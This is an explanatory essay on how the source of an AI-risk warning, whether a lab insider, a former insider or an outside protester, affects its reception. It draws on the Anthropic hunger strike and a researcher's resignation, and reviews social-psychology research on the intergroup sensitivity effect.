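# Insider and outsider critics: how the source of an AI risk warning affects its reception

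## Who counts as an insider, and what does it mean for a warning to be received?

A warning about AI risk can come from an engineer who builds the systems, a professor who studies them, or someone who has never worked with them, and listeners treat these speakers differently. Social psychologists have measured one part of this difference, called the intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people react more defensively to criticism of their group from an outsider than to the same criticism from a member. Whether a critic's position should affect how people receive a warning is a separate question, since a listener may have good reasons to trust an insider either more or less than an outsider.

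Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has heard much the same claim from inside and outside the company. In September 2025 the campaigner Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside its San Francisco offices. In The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he accuses the company of building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". He had left a letter with the lobby security guard asking the CEO, Dario Amodei, for a meeting. Two weeks later the company had not publicly replied. The strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism.

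A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, the day before. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) says the figure made news because someone whose job is to work on the problem gave it in his own name, not because it is correct.

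Both men were saying that the people who build these systems think the systems might kill everyone. The comparison is only an illustration, because their warnings differed in more than their source. AI had advanced a good deal in the year between them, Hubinger gave a number while Reichstadter staged a protest, and only Reichstadter asked the company to stop what it was doing. The insiders also did not do better in every respect, since Anthropic had not issued a corporate response to the resignation either when The Next Web published its article.

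### Some vocabulary

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They compete hard with one another, and people move between them. For example, former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It is difficult because developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts the model automatically until it scores well on examples and tasks, but a model can score well without having learned the aim its developers had in mind. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain.

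Reichstadter did not have to persuade Amodei that AI might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Amodei and many researchers had already signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

The size of the risk is disputed, and the published figures often measure different things. Hubinger's estimate has a date but no condition. In a release about a protest in London, the campaign group PauseAI (2026) gives no date, but says "most experts" put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. The phrase "most experts" is contestable, as The Next Web points out that many serious researchers put the figure far lower than Hubinger does, and that some put it at effectively zero because they doubt that AI is on course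 for such a jump in capability.

### Degrees of membership

Here, an insider is someone who belongs to the group being criticized, and an outsider is someone who does not, even if they are an expert. Former insiders have resigned or been dismissed. These definitions are workable, but in practice membership is a matter of degree. The scale below runs from the strongest to the weakest membership of a frontier lab.

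| Position | What the critic can know about the lab | Standing with its staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-serving member | Current models and plans, and the reasons behind old decisions | One of them, unless colleagues come to see an opponent |
| Newcomer | Current models and plans, little of the history | A member on paper, with trust still to earn |
| Former insider | Much of the above, up to the day of leaving | Partly one of them, depending on how they left |
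| Expert in an adjoining field | Published work, plus methods that carry over | A peer in research, not a member |
| Third-party evaluator with access | Whatever the lab agrees to show | A guest, with a professional relationship to protect |
| Complete outsider | What the lab and the press publish | None |

A third-party evaluator is an independent body that a lab allows to test its models or examine its incidents. It sits near the bottom of the scale because the scale orders people by belonging rather than knowledge, even though an evaluator may know more about how a model behaves under test than most of the lab's employees do. Belonging and knowledge also differ for other groups. Former insiders keep what they learned, though it slowly goes out of date. A newcomer has access from the first day but may not yet have any colleague's trust.

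Sociologists and education researchers have argued over similar cases for decades, because scholars often study communities they belong to. Xu's *Researchers' Positioning* reviews that literature and sets out a typology by James Banks, who separated where people grew up from whose outlook they share. Under this typology, someone from outside who has adopted a community's knowledge and values can count as an insider, while someone born into the community can seem like an outsider to other members after absorbing an "oppositional culture". In an AI lab, that second person might be a long-time employee whom colleagues have started to see as a representative of the activists.

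As that example suggests, whether someone counts as an insider depends partly on other people. *Identity, positionality and reflexivity*, an article on research by paramedics, says that a researcher's position depends on how participants and gatekeepers see them as well as on the role they choose. It also describes "in-betweeners", who identify as neither insiders nor outsiders. Xu's review reports that Nancy Naples, studying two rural towns in Iowa, found lifelong residents who still felt like outsiders because they had grown up poor or were divorced. It also reports that Innes, a member of the Cowessess First Nation who had not grown up on its reserve, found that people took much more interest in his research once he explained his connections to other members. These studies looked at interviews, not warnings, so they cannot show that people are more likely to believe a critic who states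 a connection, but they do suggest that a connection nobody knows about will not help much.

Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic, is an example of someone at the outsider end of the scale. She had been worried about AI for about three months.

### Inside the field, outside the lab

A critic's place on the scale also depends on what "the group" means. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and a co-author of the textbook from which much of the field learned AI. When he told PauseAI that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", he was an insider to AI research but an outsider to the companies he was worried about. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices days after Reichstadter began his, but to passersby he would have looked like any other protester.

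A lawyer or payroll manager at a frontier lab is an insider to the company but an outsider to the science. Each lab's staff are also outsiders to every other lab, so when an Anthropic employee criticises OpenAI, listeners at OpenAI may see the critic as a fellow researcher or as a competitor.

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "status set" for the collection of memberships and positions a person holds. Any two people will share some of these and differ in others. *Insiders and Outsiders* (Merton, 1972) uses the idea mainly to argue against a claim about knowledge. Merton was writing at a time of sharp social conflict in the United States, and his main case was the argument for a "black social science", which he took as the model for similar arguments about sex, age, religion and nationality.

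He called the claim the Insider doctrine. In its strong form, it holds that only a group's members can acquire certain kinds of knowledge, because outsiders' position in society prevents them from doing so. He contrasted it with an Outsider doctrine, which holds that detachment gives access to the truth, because members are too close to their group and mistake its parochial errors for facts. To support the Outsider doctrine, he cited Georg Simmel's essay on the stranger, who examines a group's conditions with less prejudice because habit and piety do not bind him.

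Merton rejected the strong forms of both the insider and outsider doctrines. He argued that a doctrine can't sort people by a single group membership because everyone belongs to several groups. If only women can understand women, then perhaps only young women can understand young women, and the same reasoning would keep dividing people into smaller groups that only their own members can understand. He proposed asking instead what insiders and outsiders each contribute, and how they exchange and combine their findings.

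Both doctrines appear in arguments about AI. "You have never trained one of these models" is the Insider doctrine, and "you own shares in the company" is close to the Outsider one. Merton's objection counts against using either to end a discussion, but it counts less against the more modest claim that insiders know things their lab keeps secret. An employee may have seen an unreleased model misbehave, a result that outsiders could understand if they saw it. Because this advantage comes from access rather than a way of life, it ends when the lab publishes the result or gives an evaluator access.

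Closeness also has drawbacks, which Xu's review describes well. When Dydia DeLyser studied the ghost town of Bodie as a scholar, she had worked fourteen summers on its maintenance staff. Her co-workers assumed she already knew the answers, and some thought her basic questions were a test. Christina Chavez, who studied her own extended family, found that being one of its younger members limited what she could ask her elders. A junior employee at an AI lab may likewise find it harder than an outsider would to ask why the lab believes its safety plan will work, because colleagues might wonder why they were asking.

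### Who is listening

A warning has no single reception, because its listeners want different things and can do different things about it. Five audiences recur in the history of AI warnings:

- managers, who can change what a lab trains and releases, and whose past decisions the warning usually criticises;
- colleagues, who can check the technical detail and can add their names;
- the research community, spread over universities and rival labs, which decides what counts as a serious problem to work on;
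- government, which can compel a lab to act but often depends on others to judge the technical claims;
- the public, which can check least and whose attention moves the politicians.

Reichstadter addressed Anthropic's "management, directors, and employees" and told a fellow striker he hoped to find ten people of integrity in the company. A year later, different audiences responded very differently to Coxon. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reported that two current Anthropic employees and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him, while neither of the labs he had worked for had immediately commented. The article also reported that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful.

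The intergroup sensitivity effect concerns people who hear their *own* group criticised. It may well describe Anthropic's managers listening to a protester, but it does not obviously apply to a senator or a newspaper reader, who do not belong to the lab. If insiders carry more weight with those audiences as well, there must be another reason, such as what an employee is in a position to know or what an employee risks by speaking. For a reader who distrusts the whole industry, a job at a lab could count against the speaker.

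Reichstadter was an outsider to some people, but to Thomas Sorgen he was a fellow campaigner. She had met him and other activists at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies, and became concerned about AI afterward. Within three months she was sitting beside him and considering a hunger strike of her own.

### Heard, believed, acted on

The uptake of a warning has three steps. Someone hears it, believes it, and does something differently as a result. Thomas Sorgen had gone most of the way through all three. Most warnings stop earlier, and it helps to know at which step.

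Amodei had signed the statement on extinction, so disbelief in the danger was not why Reichstadter's warning failed with him. Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiation, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Someone can accept that AI might cause extinction and still refuse all of these demands. The Next Web describes the reasoning behind such a refusal: everyone involved appears to think the risk is real, but nobody thinks that stopping alone would help, because it would give the lead to whichever company worries least. A warning often contains two claims, that a danger exists and that the listener is handling it wrongly, and a listener can believe the first for years without accepting the second.

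People can also act on a warning without believing it. A company might tighten a policy because a press story is embarrassing, or a legislator might take up a cause because voters care about it. The steps therefore need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether people believed a critic, but they need a record of decisions to find out whether anyone acted, and even then the decision may have had some other cause.

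### Leaving or speaking up

An insider with a warning must also decide whether to give it from inside the organisation or after leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual terms for that choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state declines. Exit means leaving, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns, and voice means staying and pressing for change from within. Hirschman generally considered exit easy and voice hard, because complaining takes time, effort and sometimes money. Loyalty makes people more reluctant to leave, so they stay long enough for voice to have a chance of working.

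Albert Hirschman's central worry was that exit (leaving an organization) often weakens voice (complaining from within) without reversing the organization's decline. For example, if the parents who complain most move their children from public to private schools, public school officials lose their sharpest critics and may enjoy the quiet. The same could happen at a lab whose most worried researchers leave one at a time, each for good reasons, until few remain who would object in a meeting.

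Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger, but only Coxon left. Hubinger's post expressed loyalty as well as voice: he wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". A researcher who resigns and publishes the reasons does not fit Hirschman's departing customer very well, because the resignation is also a form of voice, and may be the form that draws the most attention. The framework can't settle whether resigning works better than staying. Critics have long complained that Hirschman never explained how the costs of exit and voice, and the strength of loyalty, determine an organisation's response.

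Exit and voice can also happen far apart in time. Hirschman had been struck by the senior American officials who were unhappy about the Vietnam War but did not resign over it. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, a review for the book's fiftieth anniversary, discusses the later case of General James Mattis, who resigned as defense secretary in late 2018 after serious disagreements with President Trump but refrained from criticising him publicly until June 2020. By then Mattis had been a former insider for about a year and a half.

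## Do people accept criticism of their group better from a member?

On average, people respond better to criticism of their group when a member makes it. They think better of the critic and put less effort into fighting back. Their agreement with the criticism often changes much less, so the experiments are better evidence of how listeners will treat a critic than of whether they will believe one.

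### An Australian and a foreigner

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) gave Australians a script in which either an Australian or a foreigner praised or criticised Australia. Participants tolerated the Australian's criticisms surprisingly well but were defensive about the foreigner's. The researchers found the same pattern when the group was university students. In a further experiment, they traced the difference to people seeing criticism from a member as more legitimate and more constructive.

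The praise was included as a comparison. Someone who simply prefers Australians to foreigners would rate the Australian higher whatever the speaker said, whereas sensitivity to criticism should show up mainly when the speaker is critical. Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) point out in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions* that later researchers often dealt with the same worry by having participants rate the speaker's personality before and after reading the criticism. Their account also reveals a small flaw in the original design. A member criticised "our" group and an outsider "your" group, so some of the effect may come from the word "your".

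People can be much more receptive to criticism from a member of their group than to the same criticism from an outsider. The University of Queensland's *It’s ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004) describes a follow-up study in which Hornsey showed Australians an interview transcript whose speaker called Australians intolerant of Asians, racist toward Aborigines and uncultured. Most participants agreed when they thought the speaker was Australian, and only 5 percent strongly disagreed. When they thought the speaker was English, few agreed and half strongly disagreed. Hornsey also found that participants were just as defensive toward a foreigner who had lived and worked in Australia for several years as toward one who had never been there.

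Listeners could reasonably discount a foreigner who knew little about Australia, but they gave the long-term resident no better a hearing. Hornsey concluded that the defensiveness was not an objective response to the critic's qualifications. That seems right for claims like these, which anyone who has lived in Australia can judge. An AI lab keeps some of the relevant facts private, so its staff would have a better reason to discount an outsider than the Australians had.

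### What a better argument achieves

*Shooting the messenger* (Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor, 2013) tested four competing models of how the quality of an argument and the critic's membership combine to affect people's responses. People responded better to a critic from their own group when the argument was good, but the quality of the argument made no difference to how they responded to an outsider, so a better argument widened the gap between the two critics.

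Esposo and colleagues called the implication for outside reformers "somewhat depressing". This result makes the preference for insiders hardest to defend as good judgment, since even a listener with well-founded doubts about outsiders should give some weight to a strong argument. Still, a single study that finds no effect doesn't show that there is none, and this one could have missed a small benefit to outsiders from arguing well. The finding also means that insiders have to argue well to get their full advantage.

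### Arguing back and paying to punish

*Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) brings together ten experiments in which defending their group meant participants had to give something up, unlike simply rating a foreigner's remarks as insulting. They gave up time for their own task in the first five experiments, with 656 people, and money in the other five, with 787 people.

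Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre, in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, describe the first five in detail. In the first, 118 students at the University of Wyoming had five minutes for two tasks while a clock on the screen counted down. They read a comment saying that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, and could write as much as they liked about whether it was accurate, then spend any remaining time solving anagrams. Everyone read the same comment, but about half believed that a fellow Wyoming student had written it, and the rest that a student at Colorado State, a nearby rival, had.

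Students who thought they were answering the rival spent an average of 129 seconds on their reply, compared with 90 seconds for those answering a fellow student. That left them less time for the anagrams, and they solved an average of 3.7, compared with 5.2. The two groups disagreed with the comment to about the same extent and were about equally likely to praise Wyoming. But 21 percent of those answering the rival criticised the commenter, compared with 3 percent of those answering a fellow student. So the outsider got more attention than the insider and about as much agreement, but also more hostile replies.

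Thürmer and colleagues then gave people a reason not to argue back. In the second experiment, 153 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany had to give up part of a funny Asterix cartoon to answer a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant. They wrote for 138 seconds when they thought the commenter was American and 116 seconds when they thought the commenter was European. In the third, they could solve anagrams instead, and each one solved earned a ticket in a lottery for a $30 gift card. The difference in writing time shrank to nine seconds, which could easily be chance. People seem to defend their group less when they have something more rewarding to do.

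Thürmer describes the experiments with money in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Americans took a difficult quiz on European art and culture, and Europeans took one on recent trends and pop culture. Participants then read a comment calling their own group uncultured or antiquated. In one study they could give up some of their own money to stop the commenter from getting a bonus, and they gave up more when the commenter came from the other group. Thürmer and McCrea found that neutral comments did not provoke the same punishment, so dislike of foreigners alone does not explain it.

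### Merged companies, racial groups and dot counters

Much of this work uses nationalities and universities, but the effect also appears in groups created in the laboratory. In *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect*, Tan (2016) had people estimate numbers of dots and grouped them as "overestimators" or "underestimators". Under ordinary conditions, participants were more receptive to criticism of their group when it came from a fellow member.

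Liang and colleagues asked 452 people online to imagine working for a retailer called Sun Group, which had just bought a small company called Moon Group. During a coffee break, a colleague named Alex complains that the workplace culture is "not good at all" and that the leadership could be better. Participants' negative reactions averaged 2.71 out of 5 when Alex came from Sun Group and 3.49 when Alex came from Moon Group. A slight difference in belonging was enough to produce this effect, since participants largely accepted both versions of Alex as members of their organisation, with average ratings of 4.50 and 4.15 out of 5.

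In a second experiment, with 587 people, some participants read that the CEO wanted staff to be open to Moon Group's "fresh perspectives". This did not reliably reduce the effect. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, with scores of 2.86 and 3.18.

White, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States*, found the effect among African American, European American and Latinx American students, and again in a non-student sample. Participants' feelings toward the other group did not change the size of the effect. Unexpectedly, European Americans responded better to praise from someone of another race than from someone of their own. Simple favouritism toward one's own group would predict the opposite.

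Ireland (2024) followed this up with 827 participants from the same three racial groups, using a measure that combined agreement with how fair and constructive the remarks seemed. The gap between a member and an outsider was about three times as large among African American and Latino American participants as among European Americans. Ireland also asked whether participants would act on the criticism. For a criticism of European Americans about drug abuse, for example, Ireland asked how willing they were to volunteer with a prevention organisation. Participants disliked the outsider's remarks more, but the critic's group made no reliable difference to their willingness to act.

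### How strong the evidence is

Psychologists often express the size of a difference as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores. Thürmer and colleagues pooled their five experiments and found a *d* of 0.36 for time spent replying. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the person answering the outsider would have spent longer replying about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

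All the figures in this table represent a worse reception for the outsider. Ireland's is a close equivalent of *d*.

| Experiment | Measure | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thürmer and colleagues, Konstanz students | How constructive the comment seemed | 1.38 |
| Liang and colleagues, first experiment | Negative reactions to the criticism | 0.71 |
| Ireland | How negative the criticism seemed | 0.56 |
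| Thürmer and colleagues, five experiments pooled | Criticising the commenter | 0.50 |
| Thürmer and colleagues, five experiments pooled | Time spent replying | 0.36 |
| Liang and colleagues, second experiment | Negative reactions to the criticism | 0.28 |
| Thürmer and colleagues, five experiments pooled | Agreement with the comment | 0.22 |

The largest gap is in what people thought of the critic's intentions, and the smallest is in whether they agreed. But the Australians who read the 2004 interview did differ sharply in agreement, so the small gap in the last row doesn't hold in every case. An English visitor calling Australians racist may have offended people more than a student from Colorado calling Wyoming provincial.

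The early studies deserve some caution. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) described the classic experiments as "largely underpowered", meaning they had too few participants to detect a realistic effect reliably. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect, because only a large difference stands out from the noise. Even the Wyoming experiment was fairly small. If the true *d* for writing time is 0.36, an experiment with 118 people has roughly an even chance of detecting it, and would need about 245 people for the customary 80 percent chance. The estimates from the individual experiments varied accordingly, from 0.64 in the first to 0.14 in the one with the lottery.

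Larger studies have since supported the basic finding. Thürmer and McCrea's 2021 experiment, which had high statistical power and a plan registered in advance, found the effect again. The effect was even larger in bystanders who did not belong to the criticised group. In 2022 they cited two large registered reports, with 1,459 and 828 participants, that confirmed the effect but challenged existing theories of it. In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone collects the data, so the results should be published even if they are disappointing.

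The main weakness now is that much of the best evidence comes from one partnership, Thürmer and McCrea. Their *Beyond motivated reasoning* (2018) reported experiments on hostile reactions to outsiders' comments. An online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of it, but the same pair carried it out. The pooled figures also come from their own experiments, all with students. White's and Liang's groups provide more independent support, although Liang and colleagues mention a further experiment that they left out of their article. Many of its participants had failed a comprehension check and its results were not significant, but they made the data public.

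Most of the research comes from Western countries. Song, Zuo and Wen (2020) found the effect in China, mainly among people who identified strongly with their group. But Thürmer, Reichert and colleagues noted in *Intergroup Sensitivity Across Cultures* that no one had yet compared cultures systematically.

### What carries over to a research field

None of these experiments set out to recruit scientists or engineers. The nearest thing to a scientific discipline is the university course major, which *Does time reduce resistance to out‐group critics?* (Tan, Hiew and Hornsey, 2010) used as the group. Applying the results to an AI lab is an extrapolation, and some parts of it are safer than others.

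The hostility toward outsiders probably carries over to AI labs. Song and colleagues found a stronger reaction in people who identified more with their group. In Thürmer and colleagues' lottery experiment, the outsider's comment lowered anagram scores mainly among students who cared more about belonging to their university. Staff who joined a lab because they believe in its mission would be among those who identify most strongly with their group. A lab's long reply to an outside critic also isn't a sign that the lab accepts the warning, given how the Wyoming students used their extra 39 seconds.

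Engineers might not ignore an outsider's good argument. The criticisms in these experiments were mostly about character or culture and gave readers little to check, whereas a warning about an AI model can come with a test result that a sceptical engineer can reproduce. Esposo and colleagues' experiment would be the most useful one to repeat with engineers, using technical claims that are either well or badly supported. If engineers responded to the better evidence whoever presented it, an outsider's best strategy would be to do better research; otherwise, the outsider might do better to find an insider willing to present the warning.

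*Group processes and climate change* (Thürmer, McLeod and McCrea, 2026), listed on the University of Salzburg's *ISEai FWF Project* page, is closer to the subject of AI risk because it used calls for action on a shared danger. American and European participants rejected criticism of the West's climate record from a Chinese participant but were more accepting of the same comments from someone in either Western region. Americans accepted them as readily from a European as from another American. Belonging to the same larger group was enough for these critics, though it had not been enough for Alex from Moon Group. A frontier lab's staff could accept or reject a professor's criticism of the lab, depending on whether they think of themselves at that moment as AI researchers or as employees of the company.

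An exploratory analysis in the same study found that the critic's group mattered only to participants with at least a moderate belief in climate change. If the same is true of AI warnings, a critic's membership would matter more to people who already accept that AI could be dangerous, such as Dario Amodei, who signed the statement on extinction, than to an engineer who dismisses the danger as science fiction.

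The experimental evidence is weakest on whether criticism changes what a group does. Ireland found that the source made no difference to people's willingness to act, and outsiders may sometimes have an advantage. Rabinovich and Morton, in *Who says we are bad people*, found that outside critics had more effect on behaviour when they blamed the group's character than when they blamed its circumstances, but only if other outsiders were watching how the group responded. For inside critics, it made no difference which they blamed. A lab could therefore change a policy because of a protester's accusation even if its staff resented the accusation, particularly if reporters were watching.

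## Why does membership matter, and when does the insider's advantage disappear?

Psychologists have offered three explanations for why people take criticism better from a member of their own group. Listeners may think that a member knows more about the group than an outsider does, or that a member means well. They may also hold a general rule that people should criticise only the groups they belong to. It matters which explanation is right, because an outsider with a warning can study a lab for years and try to show good intentions, but can do little about a rule against criticism from outsiders.

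### Knowledge and motives

In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) tested whether people prefer criticism from group members because of the members' knowledge or their motives. Years of living in Australia did not help a foreign critic, though they should have if knowledge were the reason.

They also measured how experienced the critic seemed to participants and how much the critic seemed to be trying to help. They then used a mediation analysis, which checks whether a third measurement can account for the difference between two conditions. Perceived intent to help, but not perceived experience, accounted for the Australian critic's better reception. Hornsey said in the University of Queensland's release that when outsiders criticise a group, "people assume they're trying to be destructive".

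The evidence about experience is stronger than the evidence about motives. Hornsey and Imani chose which participants would read about an experienced foreigner, but they could only measure what participants thought of the critic's motives. Participants annoyed by the criticism might have decided afterwards that the critic was hostile.

In the third experiment, though, a lack of experience did hurt critics who were members. So an AI lab's lawyer who criticises how the lab trains its models might lose some of the benefit of being an employee, while an outside professor might gain little from having studied the subject for a decade.

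### A rule about who may criticise

During the European argument over refugees, *Rules of engagement* (Adelman and Verkuyten, 2019) tested two explanations of how people judge critics. If people just favour their own side, Dutch people should prefer a Dutch critic whoever he criticises. If they follow a rule against criticising other groups, they should think less of him when he criticises another group.

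In their first study, 808 ethnic Dutch participants read about a man in the city of Gouda who had put up a poster. Some read that he was called Johan Kok, and others that he was called Yusuf Hamdi, a name the researchers expected people to connect with refugees from the Middle East. Both men had been born and raised in the Netherlands and worked there. The poster read either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". Participants rated their agreement with his opinion from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree), with these average results:

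| Critic | Blames the Dutch | Blames refugees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johan Kok | 3.75 | 2.96 |
| Yusuf Hamdi | 2.92 | 3.21 |

Participants agreed with Johan more when he blamed their own group than when he blamed refugees, which loyalty to the Dutch doesn't easily explain. Overall, agreement averaged 3.48 with internal critics, who blamed their own group, and 2.94 with external critics, who blamed the other one (*d* = 0.36). Participants were also more willing to let internal critics express their opinion (4.45 compared with 3.95). It made no difference whether the poster hung in the window of a private house or a community centre.

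Loyalty still had some effect, however. Johan scored 0.83 points higher than Yusuf when the poster blamed the Dutch, but Yusuf scored only 0.25 points higher than Johan when it blamed refugees. This may be partly because Yusuf was not a refugee. Adelman and Verkuyten repeated the experiment with 404 people, and then with another 369 after making Yusuf a former refugee. People again agreed more with internal critics, by 3.43 to 3.03 in the second study (*d* = 0.26) and 3.41 to 2.87 in the third (*d* = 0.35).

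These two studies also support the explanation that insiders are more persuasive because people think they know more. Participants rated internal critics as better informed and more constructive, and together the two ratings accounted for nearly all of the difference in agreement. They contributed about equally in the second study, while constructiveness contributed more in the third. Hornsey and Imani had found no such role for perceived experience. People may infer expertise from membership and pay little attention to a critic's actual record, which would reconcile the findings. Adelman and Verkuyten also measured constructiveness slightly differently, by asking whether the man's action made a positive contribution to the debate rather than whether he meant well.

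People who belong to neither group are a cleaner test of the rule because they have no side to defend. Adelman and Verkuyten describe experiments by Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) in which British participants preferred criticism of Australians to come from other Australians rather than from Americans, Canadians or New Zealanders. Sutton and colleagues argued that people see internal criticism as a sign of caring and external criticism as an attack. If so, the rule partly reflects a generalisation people make about critics' motives.

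Thürmer and McCrea expected bystanders to voice this disapproval, but thought that only people who cared about the criticised group would give something up to punish an outsider. In their 2021 experiment, however, the larger effect among bystanders appeared in behaviour that required a sacrifice as well as in ratings.

Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, then made the systematic comparison between cultures that the field had lacked, with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four comments describing the people of some country as difficult to work with, and decided how many lottery tickets each commenter deserved. Participants received five tickets plus half as many as they awarded, so giving a commenter fewer tickets meant getting fewer themselves.

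In all three countries, people thought criticism of their own nation was less constructive when it came from a foreigner (*d* = 0.33 in Canada, 0.36 in China and 0.27 in Japan). When the criticism was about another nation, the effect was larger in Canada (0.43) and Japan (0.51) but smaller in China (0.28). Chinese participants also gave up tickets to punish foreigners who criticised China, but not those who criticised another country. Defending one's own group seems to explain the Chinese results better, while a general rule against outsiders criticising a group seems to fit the Canadian and Japanese results better.

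Neither explanation fits all of the data. People who identified more strongly with their country did not reliably react more strongly to a foreign critic. When their own country was the target, their views on how appropriate it was to criticise other groups also made no difference to their reactions. And a rule against criticising other groups doesn't obviously explain why bystanders would care more than the people being criticised.

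The bystander results widen the range of people the effect might apply to. A senator or a newspaper reader has no reason to defend a frontier lab, but may still prefer to hear criticism of it from an employee. It is unclear how far this holds for companies, since few people would object to a customer criticising a bank, even though many would think it rude for a foreigner to call Canadians difficult.

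### When members lose their advantage

Listeners may forgive a member's criticism because they assume the member cares about the group. If so, the advantage should disappear when they have reason to doubt that. Tan reviews several experiments in which it did. Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe (2004) found that the advantage disappeared when listeners thought the critic identified only weakly with the group. Hornsey, Grice and colleagues (2007) found that it also disappeared for new members. A newcomer to a lab may therefore get no better a hearing than an outsider.

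A critic's past conduct also matters. Tarrant and Campbell, in *Responses to within-group criticism*, compared critics who had kept to their group's norms with critics who had broken them. Across two studies, criticising the group hurt the norm-breakers more. An employee known for skipping meetings and ignoring company policy might be a poor choice to deliver a warning, even a correct one.

Members are also expected to be careful about who hears their criticism. In *Keeping it to Ourselves*, Elder, Sutton and Douglas (2005) found the usual preference for members when the critic spoke in private, but not when the critic spoke to a large public audience. In a second experiment, all the critics were members, and listeners thought worse of those who addressed outsiders than of those who addressed the group. Hornsey and colleagues' *Keeping it in-house* (2005) reports a similar penalty for taking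 criticism to outsiders, though not among people who identified most strongly with the group. They may care more about fixing the problem than about who hears of it.

How people react to a critic can also depend on who will see their reaction. Tan describes an experiment by Hornsey, Frederiks and colleagues (2007) in which students reacted more negatively to a critic from their own group if they believed other students at their university would see their responses than if they thought their responses were private. When the group was social science students, this happened only if the people watching had fairly high status. Some of the hostility that members show to an internal critic may therefore be meant for their colleagues or bosses to see.

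Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, found in three experiments that members who criticized their group lost their advantage over outsiders when listeners felt the group was under threat, because threat made listeners more suspicious of the members' motives. Thürmer and colleagues, introducing their experiments at Wyoming and Konstanz, cite three earlier papers in which the preference for members disappeared or reversed because the member's criticism was itself highly threatening.

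Criticism from one's own group can also hurt more, although the evidence is mixed. In *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021) asked 196 people to recall being criticised at work, once by someone from their own group and once by someone from another, such as a different department. Participants remembered the outsider's criticism as more upsetting, with negative emotions averaging 4.27 out of 7 compared with 3.82 for the insider's, but said they had done more in response to the insider's. In *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* (2024), Rösler and colleagues report experiments in which people received criticism on the spot, and criticism from their own group affected them more.

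Rösler and colleagues interpret the stronger reaction as a sign that people care more about what their own group thinks. Memory might explain the discrepancy, if people forgive a colleague sooner than someone in another department. Either way, a colleague who looks hurt by a warning has not necessarily rejected it. These studies concerned criticism of individuals, though, and people who are hurt by criticism of their own work may feel differently about criticism of their employer.

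### Black sheep

Other research suggests that people judge a bad member of their own group more harshly than an equally bad outsider, and a good member more favourably than an equally good outsider. Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens named this the black sheep effect in the 1980s. The usual explanation is that a bad member reflects on the rest of the group.

This appears to contradict the intergroup sensitivity effect, as Ma (2019) noted in a doctoral dissertation that set out to combine the two. In Ma's model, how threatened a listener feels depends on whether the critic belongs to the group, whether outsiders are listening, how accurate the criticism is, how much the listener's identity depends on the group, and how much the listener thinks media coverage will influence outsiders.

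The two effects are compatible if the reaction depends on what kind of member the critic appears to be. A group may see someone who criticises it in order to improve it as a good member, but someone who embarrasses it in public as a black sheep. The experiments on norm-breakers and public audiences fit this explanation, but so would almost any result unless researchers decide in advance which critics count as good members, which makes the explanation hard to test.

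Groups can also decide that a critic was never really one of them. Leon Festinger thought a disagreement within a group could end with the dissenter giving way, the group giving way, or the group redrawing its boundary to exclude the dissenter. Rabinovich, Morton and colleagues (2013), in *The password is praise*, showed 116 British adults an unsigned article about Britain's environmental record and asked how likely the author was to be British. On a scale from 1 to 7, the answers averaged 5.29 when the article praised Britain and 4.18 when it criticised Britain.

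A score of 4.18 is close to the midpoint, so readers of the critical article were unsure whether its author was foreign. Even that doubt could matter for anonymous warnings. If an unsigned post claims to come from inside a lab, its criticism may lead some of the lab's staff to suspect that an outsider wrote it, and the author would then get little benefit from being an employee.

### What outsiders can do

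The outsider's disadvantage does not seem to fade much with time. The "sleeper effect" is the idea that a message can become more persuasive as people forget that they distrusted its source. Hiew and Hornsey followed up with students three to four weeks after a critic had attacked the students' faculty area. The students remembered little of what the critic had said, but their greater defensiveness toward outsiders had not significantly declined.

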